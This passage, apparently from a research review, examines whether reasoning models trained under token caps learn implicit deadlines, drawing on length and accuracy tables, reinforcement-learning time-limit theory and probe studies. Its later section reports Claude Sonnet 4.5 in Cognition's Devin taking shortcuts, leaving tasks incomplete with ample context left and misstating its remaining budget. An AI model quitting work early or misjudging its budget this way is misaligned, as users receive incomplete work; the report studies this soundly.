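The study was about predicting costs and did not look for deadlines or compare training caps, but its method suggests a more specific sign of a learned deadline. A model that settles for provisional answers as it nears a deadline should produce more correct and incorrect finishes near that point, with a growing share of them incorrect. The rise in incorrect finishes would have to appear among repeated attempts at the same problem, because attempts that run long are mostly attempts at hard problems.

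Difficulty, too, only partly explains long responses. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 200 problems from past AIME exams and up to 10,000 tokens for each. The model failed to finish on 43.5% of them. A problem's place in the exam, a rough measure of its difficulty, explained less than 19% of the variation in whether the model finished.

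Some unfinished responses would never finish at any length. *To Reason but Not to Stop* raised the limit from 16,384 tokens to 65,536 for responses that had failed to end. Among the most heavily cut-down models, only 10 of 68 responses from the 7-billion-parameter version and 4 of 73 from the 14-billion-parameter version recovered. A model stuck in a loop almost never stops, so loops would lower the measured stopping rate at long lengths regardless of what the model had learned about a cap.

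### Training twice with different caps

The cleanest test is to change only the training cap. Researchers would train the same starting model twice on the same problems, once with a cap of 8,000 tokens and once with 12,000. Both runs would score truncated rollouts as zero and never mention the cap. Researchers would then give both models the same new problems with a limit of, say, 32,000 tokens, sample each problem many times, and compare the stopping rates block by block.

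If the models learned deadlines from the caps, the stopping rate would rise shortly before token 8,000 in one model and token 12,000 in the other. If they learned only brevity, the model with the 8,000-token cap would have a higher stopping rate throughout, with no rise near either cap. A rise caused by the problems would appear in both models at about the same token.

If the tighter cap made every answer a third shorter, a peak at token 9,000 in one model would move to token 6,000 in the other, even without a learned deadline. Evidence of a deadline would therefore be a peak that sits just below the cap even for problems whose usual answer lengths differ widely. A third run that fully excludes truncated rollouts from the update would be a useful comparison, because exclusion removes the direct pressure to finish.

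No published study appears to have run this test. In the closest experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model under three different length caps and counted truncated responses as wrong. They published average lengths but no stopping rates.

| Training cap | Average length on four maths tests | On MATH-500 | On AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10,177 | 5,042 | 15,956 |
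| 8,192 | 2,915 | 1,795 | 4,465 |
| 6,144 | 2,009 | 1,351 | 2,821 |
| 4,096 | 1,646 | 1,054 | 2,481 |

Tighter caps produced shorter answers, which is good evidence that the cap affects length. Much of the effect looks like a habit of brevity. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, only 15% of the starting model's responses were longer than 8,192 tokens, yet training under that cap reduced the average to less than a quarter of the cap, so most answers ended far below it. The AIME average is a little over half the cap, so some rollouts there could have hurried near the end. The model also had many chances to learn from truncation, which affected more than 45% of training responses at first and still more than 10% after 200 steps.

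The same study tried a softer threshold, a bonus of 0.5 for correct answers no longer than a target length. The cap was 16,384 tokens, which responses rarely reached. With a target of 2,048 tokens, the trained model still averaged 4,815 on AIME. Quadrupling the target to 8,192 raised the average over all four tests by only 56%. The model did not treat the target as a hard limit, which makes sense because a correct answer over the target still earned most of the reward.

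*LACONIC* (2026) tested four budgets from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, and the average response length settled near the budget each time. But its method adjusts a length penalty to keep the average near the budget, and a model can meet a limit on its average without tracking its position in any single response. ThinkPrune, a method described in a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues, may allow a better test. It gives zero reward to any response over a hard cutoff and lowers the cutoff with each round of training. Measuring stopping rates after each round would show whether a rise in stopping came earlier in the response as the cutoff fell.

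Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Cache* that training with a fixed cap encourages "premature" stopping near that cap at test time. They base this on the reward and do not test it separately. They also rely on this link to estimate models' caps, which developers rarely publish, by finding the length within which a model nearly always finishes. One small Qwen3 model accepts up to 262,144 tokens of text but finished 99.17% of its responses within 16,000, so they infer that its developers trained it to write up to about 16,000.

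That inference may be right for this model, but it would fail for policy A, which trained under a cap of 8,000 tokens and needs about 13,000 to finish 99% of its rollouts. The method assumes the typical length reflects the cap, but the test is meant to determine whether it does.

### Limits that belong to the task

Reinforcement learning researchers met a version of this problem before it arose in language models. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of time limit. Some are part of the task, as in a ten-minute game, and the agent should maximise its reward within that time. Others exist only to make training practical. For example, a robot that should walk indefinitely may train in short episodes so that it starts from many different positions. The agent should still maximise its reward over an unlimited future.

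In their two-goal gridworld, agents can learn three different behaviours from the same time limit. An agent starts in a random cell of a small grid. It receives a reward of 50 for reaching the top-right corner, 20 for reaching the bottom-left, −1 for each move and 0 for staying put. The episode ends after three steps.

The standard agent receives its location but not the time, so it can't distinguish a cell with three steps left from the same cell with one step left. This problem is called state aliasing. The agent learns a single value for each cell, which is the total reward expected from there, and updates it using its estimates for neighbouring cells, a method called bootstrapping.

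A third of the updates to cells not next to a goal come at the time limit and count no further reward. The value of such a cell therefore settles at −1 plus about 0.66 times the value of its best neighbour. A cell next to the 50-point goal is worth 49, so the cells two, three and four moves away are worth about 31, 20 and 12. An agent four moves away can't reach the goal in time and should stay put, which has a value of 0. The standard agent always heads for the nearest goal, even when it has too little time to reach it.

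A time-aware agent also receives the number of steps left. It learns to go to the nearest goal when it has enough time to reach it, and otherwise to stay where it is. This is the best policy if the time limit is part of the task.

The third agent uses partial-episode bootstrapping. When the time limit interrupts it, the update adds the estimated value of the cell it had reached, as though the episode had continued. The update assumes no further reward only when the episode really ends, such as when the agent reaches a goal. This agent learns to head for the 50-point goal from every cell, which is the best policy if the limit exists only for training.

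The difference matters when the time limit is removed. In a simulation of a one-legged hopping robot, the time-aware agent learned to lunge forward just before its 300 steps ran out, which gained distance but would have made it fall if the simulation had continued. An agent trained with partial-episode bootstrapping on episodes of only 200 steps kept hopping for at least a million steps.

Most caps on language models exist only for training. Scoring a truncated rollout as zero nevertheless treats the cap as part of the task. The update works as though nothing the model could have written after token 8,000 had any value. Pardo and colleagues call this a common mistake in tasks without a natural time limit. (Where developers intend to enforce the same cap in use, it does belong to the task and the zero is appropriate.)

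Their remedy does not carry over directly to GRPO. It would require an estimate of how likely a truncated derivation was to reach the right answer with more tokens, so that a promising one might score 0.8 instead of 0, and GRPO makes no such estimate. Masking removes the false zero but does not supply the missing estimate. GRPO does avoid the leak of value to cells out of reach, because it uses the complete reward of each rollout and does not bootstrap.

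Zero-scored truncation also puts a language model in a situation closer to the time-aware agent's than the standard agent's. Pardo and colleagues point out that if the limit never varies, elapsed time is as useful as remaining time, and an agent can measure it from the start of the episode. A language model's input includes everything it has written so far, so its input after 2,000 tokens of reasoning differs from its input after 7,000, even when the latest sentence is the same. If the model can detect its position and the cap is always 8,000 tokens, it doesn't need to be told how many remain. If the cap changes during training, as it did between Skywork's stages, the same position leaves different amounts of room at different times, and the training signal is less consistent.

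An agent can gain a lot from sensing the time. In another of their problems, an agent can wait for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, but after jumping it loses 1 on every further step. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. If the agent cannot sense the time, the best policy is never to jump. A reasoning model that has a provisional answer and a hard cap on its length is in a similar position.

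### Can a model sense how far along it is?

Some evidence suggests that training a network to end its own output makes it track length. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) compared networks trained to predict an end-of-sequence token with otherwise identical networks that were not. The internal states of the networks that predicted the token varied systematically with the length of the output so far. These networks were also worse at continuing correctly past the lengths seen in training, even when the researchers forced every network to write to the right length. The networks were older and the tasks simpler, so the result makes length tracking in today's models plausible but does not establish it.

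For reasoning models, researchers use probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a quantity from a model's internal activations. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trained probes to predict which tenth of a response the model had reached. The probes were partly successful, but less so on longer responses. According to the study, their predictions may partly reflect token position and expected length rather than real progress on the problem. A model would need only token position to follow a deadline. But the probes predicted the fraction of the response completed, and a model's activations could encode that a 3,000-token answer was nearly done without encoding that the model was at token 2,700.

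Oladri and colleagues tested whether probes could predict early on that a response would never finish. Their best result was an AUC of 0.615 at token 50, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across nine positions, probes beat simple measures of the text, such as repetition, by a small margin that was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.063). The study also counted any score below 0.5 as the same distance above it, which makes even an uninformative probe look slightly better than chance. At most, then, the model's early activations contain a weak sign that it will never finish. Having such a sign is different from sensing a length limit, and a model could do either without the other.

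In 2026 experiments on clock time, however, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex usually greatly overestimated how many minutes their tasks would take. On successful runs, the overestimate was about threefold for Claude Fable 5 and tenfold for GPT-5.6 Sol. Afterwards, the agents could say how long they had worked to within a few per cent, largely because their logs contained many timestamps. The errors grew when the experimenters supplied only a transcript, then doubled when they removed every mention of time. The agents could still roughly rank their runs from short to long, as one might expect if they could tell how much text there was but not how fast they had produced it.

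GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Codex, tended to stop after about thirty minutes regardless of the task's difficulty, which looked like a deadline. But the same model took about two and a half times as many turns in Claude Code, so the surrounding software has a large effect on when it stops. Outsiders cannot attribute the thirty minutes to a cap without knowing the limits the model trained under.

When a model uses tools, its token count doesn't reliably track the time it takes. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes total time as the sum of the time spent generating text and waiting for tools. A short transcript that includes a slow program can therefore take hours, while a longer one can take minutes.

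They also tested whether models could keep to a stated time budget, giving each one a timer and three quarters of its usual time. GPT-5.1 finished only 34% of problems from the MATH benchmark on time and checked the timer on 8% of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 always checked it and finished 75% on time, but only 33% on the harder AIME problems. After training that gave no reward for late answers, an 8-billion-parameter model finished 53% of the AIME problems on time, compared with 30% for Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size without this training. Models can therefore learn to keep to a time limit when they have a stated budget and a clock.

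A model can learn a token cap without tracking elapsed time, because every token it writes is in its context. So a model that estimates elapsed minutes poorly may still have learned a deadline measured in tokens or turns. A training timeout measured in minutes would be harder to learn, since the model can infer the time only from timestamps and similar clues in the text. If the tools always ran at about the same speed during training, a model might learn such a timeout as a number of turns. It would then stop after the same number of turns on faster hardware, leaving time unused.

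## What happens when reasoning models get more room than they were trained with

A habit learned under a cap could disappear as soon as developers lift the cap, or it could continue until further training changes it. To test this, He and colleagues took the 7-billion-parameter maths model they had trained with an 8,000-token cap and gave it the 2024 AIME problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer. The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, averaged about 12,500 tokens on these problems. The trained model averaged about 5,400, with comparable accuracy, although it had four times as much room as in training.

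Liu and colleagues trained the same starting model on a different problem set, capping responses at 8,192 tokens, then tested it with a limit of 32,768. On the same exam, the average response length fell from 13,414 tokens to 5,655, and accuracy fell from 53.1% to 51.9%. The two teams found nearly the same shortening, so one team's data or settings are unlikely to be the cause.

The habit therefore outlasts the cap, but these averages don't show what kind of habit it is. Suppose a model averages 5,400 tokens per answer and is equally likely to stop at every token. About 23% of its answers would run past 8,000 tokens. A model with a deadline, whose chance of stopping at each token became seven times as high after token 6,000, could have the same average with only about 15% of its answers running past 8,000. The share of answers longer than the old cap would therefore help to tell the two habits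 apart.

### Raising the cap again

He and colleagues also raised the cap from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens at step 540 of a training run, and compared this run with one that had the 16,000-token cap from the start. Responses began to lengthen and accuracy on the 2024 AIME began to climb as soon as the cap went up. Within about 500 more steps, accuracy had caught up with the other run's, and both levelled off at around 60%. Starting with the short cap saved about 100 hours of training over 1,000 steps.

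Some of the growth in training responses may be unrelated to learning. A response that would have run to 12,000 tokens counts as 8,000 under an 8,000-token cap, but counts in full under a higher one. The team also drops problems that the model always solved in the previous stage, so later stages contain harder problems, which need longer responses. Neither effect can explain the growth in responses on the AIME, where the problems and the 32,000-token limit stayed the same. Those responses also grew steadily longer through the second and third stages of training, as accuracy rose, and the finished model solved 69.8% of the problems.

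Further training can therefore reverse the habit within a few hundred steps. The early short cap also caused no visible lasting harm to accuracy, though the evidence comes from one pair of runs on one starting model.

The regrowth is consistent with a learned deadline that moved with the cap, but also with a habit of brevity that faded as longer answers began to earn more reward. It also suggests that some responses were still reaching the old cap at the end of the first stage. If no response had come near 8,000 tokens, raising the cap would have left all the rewards unchanged.

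### How much accuracy a short cap costs

The 7-billion-parameter models lost little accuracy under an 8,000-token cap, but a smaller model lost more. In the experiment described earlier, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B under six caps as a simple baseline for LASER, their bonus for correct answers below a target length. *DLER*, from NVIDIA, reports much better results for the same starting models under a 4,000-token cap. Both teams tested their models with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, so the test limit cannot explain the difference.

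| Results on AIME 2024 | Model size | Training cap | Average length before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1.5B | 10,240 | 15,956 → 5,458 | 28.9% → 26.9% |
| | 1.5B | 8,192 | 15,956 → 4,465 | 28.9% → 24.8% |
| | 1.5B | 7,168 | 15,956 → 3,726 | 28.9% → 23.3% |
| | 1.5B | 6,144 | 15,956 → 2,821 | 28.9% → 20.2% |
| | 1.5B | 4,096 | 15,956 → 2,481 | 28.9% → 19.2% |
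| | 1.5B | 2,048 | 15,956 → 1,029 | 28.9% → 15.8% |
| | 7B | 8,192 | 13,414 → 5,655 | 53.1% → 51.9% |
| *DLER* | 1.5B | 4,000 | 16,916 → 3,551 | 29.8% → 34.4% |
| | 7B | 4,000 | 13,241 → 3,230 | 55.4% → 55.6% |

In Liu and colleagues' runs, the smaller model lost 4.1 points on the AIME with a cap of 8,192 tokens and 9.7 points with a cap of 4,096. The exam has 30 problems, and each model attempted each one 16 times, so 4.1 points is about 20 answers out of 480. That is a small difference for a single training run, but accuracy fell further with every tighter cap. The loss was smaller on the easier problems in MATH-500, where a cap of 8,192 tokens lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 81.8%.

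A deadline alone cannot explain responses this short. Before training, more than 75% of the smaller model's AIME responses were longer than 8,192 tokens. If the trained model had written as fully as before up to token 6,000 and only then hurried to finish, those long responses would each have reached at least 6,000 tokens. They alone would have contributed at least 4,500 tokens to the average, and the remaining responses would have raised it further. The actual average was 4,465, so at least some of the shortening must have happened well before the cap, as we would expect from a brevity habit.

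The wording of the responses fits this too. As they became shorter, words such as "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively" made up a smaller share of the tokens, so the model was probably rechecking its work less often.

*DLER* argues that the lost accuracy comes from poor optimisation, not from the cap, and its recipe changes three things about the training updates:

- **Normalisation.** Truncation makes the rewards within a group noisier, so the recipe divides advantages by the spread across the whole batch instead of the group's own.
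- **Clipping.** Training software limits how much one update can raise the probability of a token. This limit mostly affected rare words that start a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The recipe raises the limit so that the model can keep learning to use them.
- **Choice of problems.** At the start of training, nearly half of the problems earned no reward on any of their 16 rollouts. The recipe discards these problems, along with those on which all the rollouts succeed, and draws others until the batch is full.

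The best evidence for the argument comes from comparisons between the NVIDIA team's runs, which all had the same cap. With standard GRPO, accuracy on the AIME kept falling as the answers became shorter. With the new normalisation, it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3 points higher at about the same length. The full recipe recovered the rest of the loss.

The comparison with Liu and colleagues is harder to interpret, although both teams used the same collection of training problems. Liu and colleagues had already raised the clipping limit, so that change is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The NVIDIA team also used 8,192 rollouts per step, eight times as many, which alone may have made the updates less noisy.

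A better training recipe does not always prevent the loss of accuracy. When the NVIDIA team trained a stronger 8-billion-parameter model with a cap of 6,000 tokens, its average response length on the AIME fell from 9,899 tokens to 3,867 and its accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They blame the public training problems, which may be too easy for such a strong model. They then recovered the lost accuracy without more training by taking the largest weight changes, scaling them down, and adding them to the original model. The merged model solved 66.7% of the problems and averaged 5,013 tokens, so partly reversing the training also restored some of the length.

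Reinforcement learning usually aims to improve the starting model's accuracy, so merely matching it is also a fairly weak result. *DLER*'s 7-billion-parameter model solved 55.6% of the AIME problems, while the Skywork model, which had the same starting model but later trained under longer caps, solved 69.8%. The two teams used different data and methods, so the cap may not explain the whole gap. But a short cap could prevent a model from learning to solve harder problems even if it doesn't harm the model's existing abilities.

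### Twenty released models and their starting points

In all these runs, the starting model wrote far more than the cap allowed. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, October 2026), a single-author preprint, covers a wider range of cases by comparing 20 released models with the models they were trained from. All 20 starting models already produced long reasoning, and they ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Yang sampled eight answers per physics or maths problem from each model and scored them at several token budgets. These included 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, as well as the training cap and the next larger budget on a fixed scale.

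Yang splits each change in score into three parts:

- **Finishing** is the part that comes from completing more or fewer answers within the budget.
- **Reliability** is the part that comes from being right more or less often once an answer is complete.
- **Reach** is the part that comes from solving problems that the starting model completed eight times and got wrong every time. Yang subtracts what the starting model scores on problems that the trained model got wrong in the same way, because either model can fail eight times by bad luck.

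The first two parts follow from the product of finishing rate and accuracy. In the earlier example, the share of finished answers rose from 60% to 90% while accuracy among them fell from 50% to 45%. Finishing contributes 13.5 points, which is the extra 30% of answers multiplied by the new accuracy of 45%. Reliability contributes −3 points, which is the original 60% of answers multiplied by the 5-point loss in accuracy. If reach is zero, these add up to the 10.5-point rise in the score.

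At budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change in score, counting both losses and gains. Most of this gain was not new ability. Yang selected problems where the trained models finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens. The trained models solved these 68% of the time, and the starting models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved them 80% of the time. On problems selected similarly at 8,000 tokens, the extra room raised the starting models from 38% to 59%, closing most of the gap with the trained models, which scored 65%.

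At each model's own training cap, the gains depended on how often the starting model already finished its answers. Four of the 20 models had starting models that often hit the cap. Their physics scores rose by an average of 7.8 points from finishing and 0.2 points from reliability. The other 16 had starting models that already finished at least 93% of their answers within the cap. These 16 models gained 0.2 points from finishing and 3.2 points from reliability, and seven of them finished less often than before. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets.

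Yang concludes that training moves the length of answers towards whatever earns the most reward within the cap. If the starting model often runs out of room, its answers get shorter. If it nearly always finishes, it gains little by finishing sooner, and longer reasoning may earn more reward by being right more often. A long cap can therefore lengthen answers, including in models that begin with short ones. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, which Yang included for contrast, finished 65% of its answers within 2,000 tokens, compared with 98% for its starting model.

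Polaris, a training recipe for models that already reason at length, is a clear example of lengthening. Yang tested two Polaris models on physics, and both scored below their starting models when limited to 16,000 tokens, but not at their own training caps, which were longer. The smaller model, Polaris-1.7B, finished less often than its starting model even at its own cap. This fits neither brevity nor a learned deadline, since a model with a deadline just below the cap should finish more often by the cap. Testing only at 16,000 tokens would also make the training look harmful, so Yang recommends testing at or above the training cap.

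The title of the paper on e3, another training recipe, claims that learning to explore "enables extrapolation of test-time compute", meaning that a model can benefit from more tokens than it had in training. In Yang's comparison on physics, e3's starting model often hit the cap, and all of e3's gain at that cap came from finishing more often. On MATH-500, where the starting model did finish, e3 was less reliable than that model. Both results come from within the training cap, so they do not test whether e3 can benefit from tokens beyond it.

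Yang also compared all 20 trained models with their starting models at the next token budget above the training cap. Eighteen were more reliable than their starting models, but only 11 finished more often. The higher reliability does not show that the trained models used the extra tokens, because a model that stopped at its old length could have kept the same advantage.

The released models differ in their data, training time and methods as well as their caps, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the cap. Yang also trained one 8-billion-parameter model with a 12,000-token cap for up to 60 updates. Its score on new problems rose from 16% to 26% because it finished more of its answers. It used half as many backtracking words per answer, such as "wait" and "actually", while its accuracy stayed the same on problems it finished both before and after training. The model seems to have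 become briefer, but the count covers whole answers, so it doesn't show whether these words disappeared throughout or only towards the end.

### When answers run past the old limit

If a model has learned a strict deadline, few of its answers should run past the old cap, even when there is plenty of room. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as Liu and colleagues and gave a reward of 1 only to correct answers of at most 4,000 tokens. In their main runs, the software let responses continue to 16,000 tokens, so an answer longer than 4,000 tokens received no reward but could still finish.

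The average length fell quickly from about 6,000 tokens to about 2,000, then levelled off while accuracy continued to change or recover. The new average was half the threshold, which suggests that responses were generally short. Some still ran well past the threshold, since the rollouts that earned no reward averaged about 6,000 tokens. That average reveals little about how common overlong responses were, because the unrewarded group includes all of them by definition.

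Other runs used an ordinary cap, which cut responses off at 4,000 tokens. The models were trained only on maths problems, but the team also tested them on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Answers there also became shorter during training, but their average length stayed above 4,000 tokens in the published curves, so at least some answers, and probably many, ran past the old cap. The tendency to write less had carried over from maths to code, but a strict 4,000-token deadline had not. The models may still have learned a weaker deadline, or one that applies only to maths.

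Longer answers are not necessarily better, and the team found that the ranking of training methods depended on the test limit. The model trained with the length reward from Kimi k1.5, which favours the shortest answers in each group, was the most accurate at a limit of 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy collapsed at 32,000. With LASER's bonus for shorter correct answers, accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell early in training and later recovered. Testing only at the old cap would not have revealed the collapse or the recovery.

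The choice of problems also affected whether a short limit did serious damage. Training only on hard problems, which the starting model solved at most half the time, made responses collapse to very short lengths and lowered accuracy on several tests. Wu and colleagues attribute this to having too few correct answers to reward, which let the length penalty dominate the updates. Training only on easier problems avoided the collapse and gave about the same accuracy on the hard 2025 AIME as training on the full set. Skywork's successful first stage may therefore have depended on having enough problems the model could solve within 8,000 tokens. The Skywork team did remove problems that the starting model never solved.

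ThinkPrune lowered its cutoff from 4,096 tokens to 3,072 and then 2,048 over three rounds of training. Liu and colleagues tested its released models by forcing the reasoning to stop after a set number of tokens, up to 8,000, and asking for an answer. At the larger budgets, the models did about as well as those trained with LASER's bonus, but they struggled on difficult problems even when more tokens were available. Like the Skywork result, this suggests that a habit learned under the cap persists after the cap is lifted. The models may have learned to be terse in general or to finish within 2,048 tokens, and this test can't distinguish the two because either habit would leave the extra room unused.

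### Looking for a peak below the old cap

He and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and *DLER* mainly report averages, which cannot show a peak in answer lengths just below the old cap. Yang's finishing rates give a little more information, because the share of answers that finish within 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens is a point on the cumulative distribution of lengths. But these points are too far apart to show such a peak. If many more answers finish within 8,000 tokens than within 4,000, the additional answers could be spread evenly between the two limits or bunched just below 8,000.

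Average length also depends on how good a model is at the task. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) compared two language models on 303 text-based games that allow at most 512 turns. Neither model had trained on the games. The larger one, Qwen3.8-27B, scored higher than Qwen3.5-4B on 270 of them, and its games lasted 23.9 turns on average, compared with 72.8 for the smaller model. The paper attributes the difference in length to stronger players reaching the goal directly while weaker ones repeat unproductive moves. Reinforcement learning also makes models better at their tasks, so some of the shortening after training could come from improved skill rather than a change in the tendency to stop.

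*DLER* comes closest to showing a learned deadline. In one training run, which used the new normalisation and clipping but did not filter the problems, responses levelled off at about 2,000 tokens, half the cap. With the full recipe, which added filtering, responses shortened quickly at first but later grew again until they used most of the 4,000 tokens. Both runs had the same cap, so a cap alone does not determine how long a model's responses are.

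The NVIDIA team attributes the plateau at 2,000 tokens to easy problems. Later in training, the model solved nearly 40% of the problems on every attempt, usually with short answers, and the team believes it overfitted to these problems. But a problem that the model solves on every attempt provides little or no training signal under these methods. Filtering out such problems may have helped mainly by filling the batch with problems on which some attempts failed and longer reasoning could make a difference.

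The plateau looks like a tendency toward brevity. The later growth looks more like the effect of a deadline, because a model that can tell when it is running out of room can safely use most of it. But a general lengthening of all answers could produce the same curve.

The lengths of the finished models' answers are another hint. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 3,551 tokens on the AIME, or 89% of the old cap, but only 1,652 on easier maths problems. The NVIDIA team also counted the reasoning steps in the 7-billion-parameter model's correct and incorrect AIME answers separately.

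| Average reasoning steps per answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 245 | 108 |
| Incorrect answers | 736 | 131 |

After training, incorrect answers averaged roughly 3,900 tokens, estimated by multiplying their average number of steps by about 30 tokens per step. This method is imprecise, and for all answers together it gives a result about 6% too high. Incorrect answers thus ended, on average, close to the old 4,000-token cap, although the model had about 28,000 tokens left. They were only about a fifth longer than correct answers, compared with three times as long before training.

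This is consistent with the model settling for an answer as it neared token 4,000. But the number of steps in correct answers also fell by more than half, so the model had become briefer in general. Less rechecking and fewer endless loops would shorten the failed attempts most, because those contained the most repetition. The lengths of individual failed attempts could distinguish the two explanations. If most end between 3,500 and 4,000 tokens, the model has probably learned a deadline, whereas a spread from 2,000 to 8,000 would mean the average is near the cap by coincidence.

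## Agents that wrap up before they need to

The models in the previous section each wrote one long answer without using tools. An agent works through many shorter steps, and if it stops early it may hand over a program with features missing. The best-known case, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, involves the context window, a different limit from the training caps discussed so far.

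The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can work with at once, including its own output. Every command an agent runs and every file it reads adds to this text, so a long session can fill the window.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 near the end of its window

The fullest account of the behaviour is Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025). Cognition had to redesign Devin, its coding agent that runs on other companies' models, because the new model behaved differently from earlier ones.

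As a session approached the context limit, Sonnet 4.5 began to summarise its progress and became quicker to settle on a fix and close the task. Wrapping up is sensible when the window is almost full, but the model also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it had plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise. Cognition called the behaviour "context anxiety", which describes what the model did and is not evidence that it felt anything.

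Cognition first tried to correct the behaviour with forceful instructions at the start of the conversation. These were not enough, so the developers repeated them at the end of the prompt. They then switched on a version of the model that Anthropic was testing, which had a window of one million tokens, while still limiting their own use to 200,000. The model went back to working normally, without the shortcuts.

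Early in a session, the model ran many commands and read many files in parallel, but it became more cautious near the limit of its context window. Cognition suggests that training taught the model to anticipate how much text its tool calls would produce. Working in parallel also filled the window faster, so the model began wrapping up even earlier.

The model wrote notes to itself as well, saving summaries in files without any instruction to do so. It did this more near the end of the window, and it wrote longer summaries when the window was shorter. Sometimes it spent more tokens on summaries than on the problem itself. Cognition tried relying on these notes in place of Devin's own memory system, but performance fell because the notes left out details of the task. (Notes meant for later use also bear on what the model's goals might be, which a later section takes up.)

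All of this comes from one company's experience building a product. Cognition does not report how often the model stopped early, either before or after enlarging the window. It does report that the new Devin was twice as fast as the old one and scored 12% better on an internal test, but those figures reflect the combined effect of the whole redesign and the change of model.

### A countdown in the conversation

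According to the October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, Anthropic's software gave Sonnet 4.5 the size of its context window at the start of a conversation. After each tool call, it added an updated token count, for example 35,000 of 200,000 tokens used and 165,000 left.

Anthropic calls this feature context awareness. *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, which introduced tools for long sessions alongside Sonnet 4.5, already described it as built into the model. The October documentation adds that Anthropic trained the model to use the information to keep working "until the very end". It compares a model without the countdown to a cooking show contestant without a clock.

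The training of Sonnet 4.5 on remaining-token counts is therefore documented, but its stated purpose was the opposite of the effect Cognition saw. A December 2025 version of Anthropic's *What's new in Claude 4.5* claims that context awareness helps prevent models from abandoning tasks prematurely.

Such training could still have produced the behaviour by accident. Suppose a training rollout received no reward if it filled the window before the agent finished the task. The best action would then depend on the number of tokens left in the latest update. With 150,000 left, the agent should keep testing its code, while with 5,000 left it should submit what it has. A model that overgeneralised from this might start wrapping up with 60,000 left. Anthropic has not described how it scored rollouts that ran out of room, so this is only a possible explanation.

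The low estimates are harder to explain. The model receives updates only after tool calls, so it has to allow for what it has written since the last one. If it relied on the old count, it would overestimate the remaining room. Cognition doesn't mention the countdown, and neither company explains the error. The precision is what one might expect from a model that had seen many exact counts in training.

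### Why the larger window points to a belief

Cognition's remedy works as a rough experiment because it changed the size of the window without allowing longer sessions. Anthropic set the countdown to match the available window, which was 200,000 tokens as standard and one million in the test version. An agent that had used 180,000 tokens would have read that 20,000 remained with the standard window and 820,000 with the larger one.

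If training had taught the model an implicit deadline at a fixed position, around token 180,000, it should have hurried at that point in both sessions. The hurrying stopped when the window grew, which suggests that it depended on how much room the model appeared to have left. This is consistent with the model acting on a belief about its remaining budget.

A decline in quality over long sessions doesn't fit either. Anthropic's *Context windows*, in a version from June 2026, warns of "context rot", in which a model becomes less accurate and recalls less as the text in its window grows. This could cause careless work late in a session. In Anthropic's internal test of agents that search for information, automatically deleting old tool results improved performance by 29%. But a session with 180,000 tokens should suffer about as much in a large window as in a small one, so context rot cannot explain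 why Cognition's remedy worked.

The model could have learned a simple rule, such as wrapping up whenever the displayed number is low, so the result does not show that it formed an estimate in any rich sense. Under Cognition's remedy that number never fell below 800,000, so the rule would never have applied. Following such a rule would still be a response to a stated limit, so the rule would not be an implicit deadline.

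Cognition compared two versions of a service that might have differed in more than the number shown to the model. A cleaner test would keep the same version and change only the countdown. Researchers can no longer repeat the original comparison in the same form, because the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Context windows* lists Sonnet 4.5 as deprecated, with a window of only 200,000 tokens.

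### Summarising in place and starting afresh

Anthropic's engineers saw the same behaviour when they built agents to write whole applications over several hours. An Anthropic engineering post compares two ways of handling a context window that is filling up.

Compaction replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary, and the same agent continues from the shortened history. A context reset clears the window completely and starts a new agent, which reads a structured handover describing the state of the work and the next steps. Compaction alone was not enough for Sonnet 4.5 to perform well on long tasks, so resets became essential. Resets made the system slower and more complicated, used more tokens, and depended on the handover containing everything the new agent needed.

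Compaction makes room, so a model that tracked its room correctly should have relaxed afterwards. The post explains that the anxiety can persist because compaction does not give the agent "a clean slate". The summary may, for example, carry over remarks about running out of space or plans to finish quickly, and the model may continue in the same vein. The anxiety could therefore still come from a belief about the budget, but a mistaken one that the text still supports.

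The timing of the two methods may matter too. Software usually compacts a conversation when the window is nearly full, so the agent approaches the limit again in every cycle. In Anthropic's earlier set-up, a coding agent worked on one feature at a time and then handed over to the next session. If most sessions ended well before the window filled, the agent would rarely have come close enough to the limit to hurry.

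The post reports no measurements of early stopping under the two methods, so neither explanation is established. A reset also removes stale and confusing text, so some of its benefit could come from reducing context rot. The post presents resets as a remedy for both early stopping and context rot.

### Two accounts of Opus 4.5

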